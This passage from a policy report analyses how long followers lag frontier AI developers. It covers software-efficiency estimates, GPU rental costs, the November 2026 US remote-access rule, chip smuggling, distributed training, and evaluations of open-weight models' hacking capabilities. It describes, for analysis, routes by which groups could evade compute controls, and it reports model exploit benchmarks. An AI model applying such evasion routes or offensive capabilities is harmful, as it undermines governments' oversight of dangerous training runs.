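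The 2024 study also made the clearly false assumption that every developer had equally good software in any given year. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, even after adjusting for release date. That is more than a year of progress at Ho's rate of 10x a year, so comparing two models released a year apart is a poor way to measure the rate.

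Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how the assumption can bias the result. Suppose companies with better software use less training data because they can win customers with less. The statistical model has no measure of software quality, so it underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. If the companies with the best software also use the most data, the model underestimates the effect of time instead.

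Some evidence suggests that the 2024 figure is too high. In experiments that hold software fixed, loss falls with more data at an exponent of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. The study divides by this exponent to estimate the rate of progress, so its exponential growth rate could be nine times too high. Correcting for that would turn 3x a year into about 1.13x. Ho, whose study this argument criticizes, called it potentially devastating. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument because the two results could differ for many other reasons.

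Mertens and colleagues' results also suggest why fitted lines tend to give higher numbers. They find that the software shared by the whole field improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5x a year. Over about two years, however, the least compute any major developer used to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. A fitted line follows the most efficient model at each date, while the shared figure describes a typical developer. The first follower may therefore reach a capability much sooner than the average one, although some of the most efficient small models may have been trained specifically for the test.

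### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates assume a single yearly rate of software progress for everyone. The 2024 study implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual inventions behind that gain.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They replaced modern parts of small language models, such as the optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters during training, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than 2x. The individual gains over an older design multiply to 21.7x, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9x more efficient because the improvements overlap.

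Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: 2x for using only part of the network on each piece of text (mixture of experts), 3x for better data, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The total was about 76x, which left a gap of about 290x.

To explain the gap, they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. After subtracting the loss that no model can remove, they found that the remaining loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the remaining loss by 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

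That small difference adds up. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute that grows in proportion to

C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39

so the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4x for every tenfold increase in compute. The measured advantage was 7.9x at a fairly high loss and 29x at a lower one. Extended to a large 2023 run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth 352x.

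One other change depended on scale. Until 2022, many developers followed a rule that made large models too big for the amount of text they learned from. Correcting it made little difference to small runs, but made training 3.7x more efficient at the 2023 scale. Together with 2.6x from all other changes, this brings the total gain to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically.

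Large spenders therefore benefit most from better software. Over a decade, software improved by a factor of thousands for the largest training runs, but it may have improved only about 20x for someone training with 10¹⁶ operations. That is less than the 32x expected from better chips under Moore's law.

Suppose developers keep the same modern Transformer and only use more compute each year. Their software appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A follower repeating today's frontier run already has the Transformer, so it gains nothing from that apparent progress. Its software gains must come from inventions made after that run, and if those improve efficiency by less than 3x a year, the example follower will wait longer than 3.1 years.

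The main weakness is that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude from experiments that reached about 10¹⁷ operations. The growing advantage of Transformers is well supported at small scale, but its size at the frontier is much less certain. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, compared with the original 22,000x. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as Transformers, so the estimated gap could be too wide. The experiments also didn't test better data or the training methods behind reasoning models.

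Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives reasons to think scale matters even more. Other experiments suggest that mixture of experts is worth 7x to 20x in larger runs, and that its value also grows with compute. Training small models to reason probably works badly, though nobody has measured this cleanly.

### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software improved 10x a year, it would have improved about a millionfold in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the improvement came from better training data, though Millidge also saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more.

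In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one publicly known recipe for building a model and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed to get the same results by 12x, and better recipes cut it by 3.7x. Using both cut it by about 15x, or 1.57x a year.

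This is stronger evidence than a regression because Patel and Han chose the combinations themselves. But they worked at a small scale, where careful data selection probably helps most. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering can do more harm than good. The experiment also left out synthetic data, expert-written data, and all training after the main run. Better recipes also kept very large runs from failing, a benefit this experiment couldn't measure.

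A real example gives a similar result. Byrnes (2026) notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, or 2.5x a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. At this rate, a $1 billion training run would cost $10 million after five years. However, GPT-2 was a small model, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that gains may be larger for frontier models.

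By Byrnes's rough estimate, 6x of the fall came from hardware, 8x from data, 5x from algorithms and 2.5x from better use of the chips. Gains in that last category are easy to count twice. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects this figure includes work to adapt software to new chips, which also appears in estimates of hardware progress. The lag formula multiplies the efficiency and hardware rates, so any overlap makes the lag look too short.

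### What this does to the lag

The table shows how long followers with three fixed budgets would wait to repeat a $1 billion run.

| Software progress per year | $1 million budget | $10 million budget | $100 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 8.1 years | 5.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2x | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 3x | 4.6 years | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10x | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 10 months |
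| 20x | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 8 months |
| 50x | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | 6 months |

In the earlier example, finding a dangerous capability and responding to it took two and a half years. At 2x a year, the response would come 1.7 years before the follower with $10 million could afford the run. At 10x, it would come more than nine months after that point, and at 50x, about 17 months after.

Slow progress helps the second view, because governments would have time to build defenses after the first warning. It also helps the third view, because a ceiling on training runs would last longer. After three years, a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ if progress were 2x a year, but to 8 × 10¹⁹ if it were 50x. A single unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips, which the MIRI draft allows, could perform 8 × 10¹⁹ operations in under two hours.

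Supporters of the third view can still treat fast progress as a reason to act sooner. The second view would have to change more, because defenders could no longer wait to see what a frontier model can do before deciding what to prepare for.

If gains depend on scale, a ceiling on the size of training runs looks more practical. Forethought points out that the MIRI draft's case for banning some AI research rests partly on the 3x figure. If the largest runs stopped growing, much of that progress might stop too, and governments would have less need to limit research. Slowing research while letting training runs grow would work less well than people hoped, because larger runs make good ideas easier to spot. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

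Scale dependence also supports the first view, because a developer that tests each time compute grows would be testing when new algorithms help most. Mertens and colleagues' findings support it too for the best models, where compute explains 80% to 90% of performance. They find that software matters much more for smaller models, the ones most followers can afford.

If better data is the main cause, the fourth view is stronger, because compute would then be a poor measure of a developer's progress. Followers could also catch up by downloading a good dataset, which a ceiling on new training runs wouldn't stop.

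Past rates may not continue. AI companies already report that their models speed up research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether this could make progress keep accelerating without more compute or more human researchers, and finds that it does in 49% of simulations. This happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Fast software progress would therefore shorten the lag now and make it more likely to shrink further.

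### An experiment that could settle it

Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithms, instead of studying what companies chose. The natural next step is to repeat Patel and Han's comparison at larger scales. Researchers would train models with recipes and datasets from several years at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations, include the training that follows the main run, and test skills such as hacking as well as general knowledge. If newer software's advantage kept growing with compute, Gundlach and colleagues would be right about scale. If it stayed the same, a single yearly rate would be a fair description.

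This would be affordable. Karpathy paid about $3 an hour for each H100 chip. At that price, and at the speed given earlier for a 16-chip cluster, a run of 10²² operations would cost about $8,000. Running each of seven recipes on each of seven datasets would cost about $400,000, though tuning the runs properly would cost several times more. A run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $800,000, so researchers could afford a few to check whether the trend held.

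A public experiment would still miss the software that companies keep secret. Government testers such as UK AISI and CAISI could ask frontier developers how much compute they would now need to match a model they trained a year ago. A developer could estimate this from smaller test runs without revealing its methods, and the testers could ask for the results to check the estimate.

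## Who can buy or rent enough computing power?

Better software reduces the number of operations a follower needs, but the follower still has to find chips to perform them. Few followers own enough chips, so most would have to rent them from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centers and charges by the hour.

### What it costs to rent a training run

Consider a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, half as large as GPT-4's. During training, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed. The run therefore takes

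10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

which is about 7 million chip-hours. A developer with 5,000 chips would finish in 58 days and, at $2 an hour for each chip, pay $14 million. (The MIRI draft's estimates for 16 H100s imply chips about 2.5 times faster, which requires calculating with less precise numbers. A follower who managed that would pay 60% less.)

Buying the chips would cost far more than renting them for two months. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* lists an asking price of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s, so 5,000 chips would cost about $203 million, not including a building or electricity.

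The $2 price is out of date. One-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals and were advertised at a median of $3.53. By November 28 the going rate was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

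| H100 rental price | Per chip-hour | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $11.8 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $16.3 million |
| Actual deals, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $19.0 million |
| Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $24.5 million |
| Going rate, November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | $20.5 million |

The run now costs about $20 million. Renting GPT-4's training compute would cost about $41 million at the November price, compared with an estimated $40 million when OpenAI trained the model. The comparison is rough because the older estimate doesn't include a cloud provider's profit, but it suggests that followers who rent have gained much more from better software since 2023 than from cheaper chips.

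### The 2026 shortage

The example follower's wait of 3.1 years assumes that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year. But since January 2026, rental prices have risen 35% for the H100, 160% for the newer H200 and 120% for the B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did at the start of the year.

Renting newer chips doesn't make computing cheaper. In late November, a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times the price of an H100, but was only a little over twice as fast.

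Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says the most likely cause of the shortage is that Anthropic and OpenAI were both buying computing power faster than the industry could add it. Memory chips are scarce too, and the research firm TrendForce expects that to last through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Large companies can secure supplies with long contracts, which leaves smaller ones to pay the higher prices.

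This lengthens the lag, but only slightly if the shortage ends. Suppose rents rise 35% in one year and price-performance then goes back to improving 1.49x a year. By the end of that first year, the follower can afford half as much computing as the formula predicts, and it needs nearly six months to make up the difference. If rents fall back to the old trend, the delay disappears. If rents instead stayed flat permanently, the wait would be 4.2 years.

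During the worst of the shortage, money wasn't always enough to get computing power. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that providers had sold out of every type of chip available on demand, and customers who had chips wouldn't give them up.

By the end of the year, prices had begun to fall for some customers. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips and is looking to rent more, said prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for large blocks of chips with fast connections between them. The example run would need about 5,000 chips, which puts it at the boundary between the two groups.

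A rich follower could still rent a much larger cluster. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX was seeking a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s at around $5 per chip-hour, with delivery in early 2027. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the tenant could perform 10²⁶ operations in 58 days for about $350 million.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI output fell. Training a model therefore became more expensive for a follower, while paying to use someone else's became cheaper.

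### Who holds the chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that around 16 million of these were running, if installation takes three months.

| Company | Computing power at the end of 2025, in H100s | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | Chips owned, about half of them serving cloud customers |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | Chips owned, many of them choosing posts and advertisements |
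| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mostly rented |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Mostly rented |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Mostly in its own data centers |

The top developers probably used less than half of the operating total, which left the equivalent of at least 8 million H100s in other hands. The 5,000 chips in the example are less than 0.1% of that. Much of this capacity already has users, such as smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models. Still, there are so many chips that scarcity alone won't delay a determined follower's run of 10²⁵ FLOP for long. The largest known data center, xAI's Colossus 2, now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the efficiency assumed above, it could finish the run in under five hours.

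The leading laboratories' share of the world's computing power may grow. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world's total has been tripling. If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the total, and both quadrupled their computing power each year while the total kept tripling, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. Everyone else would still have roughly 50 times as much computing power as today, because the total would have grown 243-fold. Epoch AI doubts that the total can grow this fast for long without an economic transformation.

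Computing power is more concentrated by country than by owner. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. A follower in any other country will probably rent from a company that one of those two governments can regulate.

### Costs beyond the final run

The $20 million pays for one successful run. A developer first trains many smaller models to settle on a design, and some large runs fail. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while Grok 4's training run cost an estimated $500 million. Much of OpenAI's money went on serving customers, but a single final run is still a small part of what a leading developer spends on computing.

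Suppose a follower spends twice as much on experiments and failed runs as on the final run, and a third of its whole budget goes to staff. The project then costs about $92 million, 4.5 times the cost of the final run. In the earlier example, the cost of a run falls 4.47x a year, so counting the whole project adds at least a year to the wait. A follower that copies a published design can skip many of the experiments, but it still has to find staff who can keep thousands of chips working together for two months.

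Good training data also costs money, and one cheap source of it is becoming harder to use. Z.ai and Moonshot, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, have found it harder to train on the outputs of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since those companies improved their safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead.

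### Cloud providers as a checkpoint

A manufacturer can't see how its chips are used after selling them. A cloud provider keeps its chips, so it can see how many a customer uses and for how long, and can switch them off during a training run. Renting makes training cheaper for followers, but it also makes training easier for a government to stop.

Most proposals begin by requiring the provider to identify the customer, with checks modeled on those banks make. Beyond a name and a credit card, the provider needs to find out who owns the customer, whether the customer is passing the computing power on to someone else, and how much it is renting through other accounts.

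The US government has attached some of these checks to chip exports. Since January 15, 2026, it has considered sales of certain chips to China, such as the H200, case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that exporters must list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and must verify that there are limits on who can log in and on moving model weights.

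Because these checks are about nationality, they wouldn't stop an extremist group that rented 5,000 chips through a company it owned in a friendly country. To catch such a group, providers would have to ask every customer above a certain size what the chips were for. That seems manageable, since few customers spend $20 million on two months of computing.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies were able to rent chips they couldn't buy. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centers there sold computing time to Chinese customers. In May 2025 BIS called training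 models for Chinese companies a warning sign of possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). In May 2026 BIS repeated in new guidance that chips for Chinese-owned companies needed a license wherever those companies were (BIS, 2026).

A rule in force since November 19, 2026 covers renting directly. It applies to data centers anywhere in the world that give a company with headquarters or a parent in China, or in certain other countries such as Russia and Iran, access to more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main duties:

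- Suppliers need a license to send covered chips to such a data center.
- Operators need one too if they start renting chips they already have to these customers.
- Exporters have to keep records of how the data center checks who owns its customers, and must treat missing information as a warning sign.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, except for American companies that file monthly reports.

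The threshold is fairly low. At the efficiency used above, 750 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than two years to match GPT-4's training compute. That is too slow for a company that releases a flagship model every six months, but a company willing to wait longer could still do the training for about $19 million a year.

The threshold also covers "linked" data centers that share computing resources or workloads. Without that provision, a company could stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of ten operators and combining them.

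Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. An unnamed person told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The same person thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and looked for capacity in Europe, where the new rule also applies.

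Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases would less than double its lag. If each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before, the longer interval would add six months to the lag just before the next release and three months to the average lag. The lag would grow more if Moonshot also had to shrink its training runs.

The rule may help followers it doesn't cover. Southeast Asian operators are offering their capacity to other customers, and an unusual number of B300 systems has appeared on the second-hand market, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). This could lower rents for everyone outside the listed countries, including groups that governments worry about more than they worry about Moonshot.

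The ban's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS once advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, BIS later backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It now says the ban has existed since 2023.

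### Smuggled chips

Companies that can't rent may buy from smugglers, who get chips legally in one country and divert them across the border. Banned chips worth $1 billion entered China within a few months of April 2025, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. At the H100 price given earlier, $1 billion would buy about 25,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in 12 days. However, buyers probably paid more per chip, and many companies shared the chips.

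Smuggling has since become much more expensive. Freedom Bunker, citing the South China Morning Post and Reuters, reports that a server with eight B300s costs about $3 million in China, up from around 4 million yuan (roughly $550,000) in late 2025. American buyers pay $770,000 to $1.2 million. Under the lag formula, a follower who pays 2.5 to 4 times as much for computing waits another 7 to 11 months. Delivery can take several weeks, and one reseller had no B300s left to sell or rent, only older chips.

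These prices are good evidence that export controls restrict supply, since nobody would pay them if there were an easier way to get the same chips. But high prices also reward smugglers, and smuggled chips are hard to find. *The Closing Window* notes that smuggling may leave no formal records, such as bank transfers or shipping documents, for investigators to trace.

### Training across scattered machines

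A follower might also avoid the checkpoint by spreading a run over many small clusters. Chips in one data center exchange results after every training step, which is far too much traffic for the public internet. Developers who train across several sites therefore let each site work alone for many steps, then combine compressed summaries of each site's changes to the model.

Public runs of this kind have been small. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The example run, at 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 20 times larger than Covenant-72B's. If public runs kept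 growing at the same pace, they would reach that size around early 2028, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

For now, scattered training is a poor way to get around the November rule. It would become a serious option if the method kept improving, because each provider would see only a small customer. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet companies to look for the traffic such a run produces, but says a competent adversary might disguise that traffic.

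### How to tell whether cloud control lengthens the lag

Operators that already served Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, so the evidence will come during 2027. BIS will decide each application separately, and if it approves most of them, the license requirement will have little effect to measure.

Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers do, according to Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Others, including Z.ai and DeepSeek, have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. If the US rule on overseas computing works, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind the frontier than those two.

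Release dates alone won't show the effect of the limits on renting computing power. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late when the limits took effect, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and Moonshot faces both the safeguards and the limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards mainly affect the later stages of training, while the limits on renting will affect the large first run. Evaluators should therefore look at the first run. Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, size and amount of training data, which is enough to estimate the training compute.

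If Kimi K4 used several times as much training compute as Kimi K3, Moonshot will have found chips elsewhere. If its compute barely grows while DeepSeek's keeps rising, the rule will probably have lengthened Moonshot's lag. That effect could be temporary. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but expects Chinese developers to be less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later because of the move to domestic chips.

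## How far behind are the followers in practice?

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly two to eight months, depending on the model and the test. Under the lag formula, a follower with $10 million should need about three years to repeat a $1 billion training run. The companies that publish open-weight models are richer than that follower but much poorer than the leaders. Two of them, Z.ai and MiniMax, together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

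### Measuring general ability

The simplest method compares dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first scored as well on an index of general ability. On November 4, 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that a Claude model had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

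A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release, so an average is more informative. Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months by this standard, which is generous because an open model counts as having caught up even if it comes out ahead in only 5% of resampled test results. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag was six months. Its October 2025 analysis had found an average lag of three months since the start of 2023.

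Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This lag is longer than the open-weight lag partly because American companies also release open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was only 71 days behind at its release by Raschka's method.

CAISI uses a method from exam research. It gives each model an ability θ and each test question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

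p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in five fields, including mathematics and hacking, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, had about 12 times higher odds of solving a given task.

Mozilla, which advocates open models, instead compared models by their METR time horizons. It put the gap at about 4.4 months, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

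### Measuring cyber skills

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. Some suit a technical person with little security experience. The hardest eight usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

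The second kind of test was a set of simulated networks. The main one, The Last Ones, is a corporate network with about 20 machines, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

Together these results gave a lag of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model may also get stuck because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it knows how to carry out the next step. The networks also have no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack.

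In late July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before its weights were due to be released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2 and with the strongest American models, whose outer safeguards the testers had switched off. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

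| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, on average | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes did not state the lag in months, and they ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

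GLM-5.3, released in August, did much better. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had been preparing for had arrived, five months after the company announced Mythos Preview.

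CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index and estimated a longer lag for the same model.

| Measured by | Date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
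| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed models, time horizon | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | September 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | About 4 months |
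| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |

### Why the figures disagree

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, but on CAISI's it looked eight months behind. It scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Epoch AI thinks makers of open-weight models tune them to public tests more aggressively, so its own four-month estimate may be too short. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its eight-month estimate more credible, although outsiders can't check the private tests.

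Token limits also affect the result. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the hacking tasks it could complete from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured by how long they take a person, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A low limit therefore understates the ability of any model that makes good use of more tokens. Equal token limits also hide differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could run the weaker model about 70 times as often, which would make up for some of its lag.

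A model's general score is a poor guide to any particular dangerous capability. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 overall matched a model from six months earlier, but in cyber skills it matched one from only four months earlier. Kimi K3, by contrast, was strong in general but weak at hacking.

The evaluators don't agree on the trend either. UK AISI found a shrinking gap in cyber skills, while CAISI's general results show a widening one between the United States and China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that another index shows a steady gap. SemiAnalysis suggests that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company makes an advance and narrowing as the others work out what it did and catch up. If so, two measurements taken at different points in a cycle reveal little about the long-term trend.

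All these figures probably understate the true lag, because they count from the day a company releases a model. The leader has the capability earlier, while it tests the model internally, and may never release its best models. If the leader had a model for two months before release, a measured lag of four months is actually six months for someone waiting to download an equal one. The correction is smaller for a rival company, since it also has its own model for a while before release.

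The figures are also backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this kind of measure from a forward-looking gap, the time until followers match today's best model. Governments trying to prepare need the forward-looking gap, but nobody can measure it until the followers have caught up.

### Three events that one figure hides

The lag behind a leading model can mean the time until another rich laboratory trains an equal one, until a developer publishes the weights of an equal one, or until a small group can train one itself. These events can be years apart, and a single lag figure doesn't show which of them it measures.

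The first can happen very quickly. For example, GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. New companies can also quickly catch up with other followers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), observed that many Chinese companies took only six months to get close to the best open-weight models.

Developers may publish a model's weights some time after training it, or not at all. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alibaba kept the weights of its Qwen3-Max private. If the few companies near the frontier all stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag would grow every day, even if their ability to train models hadn't changed.

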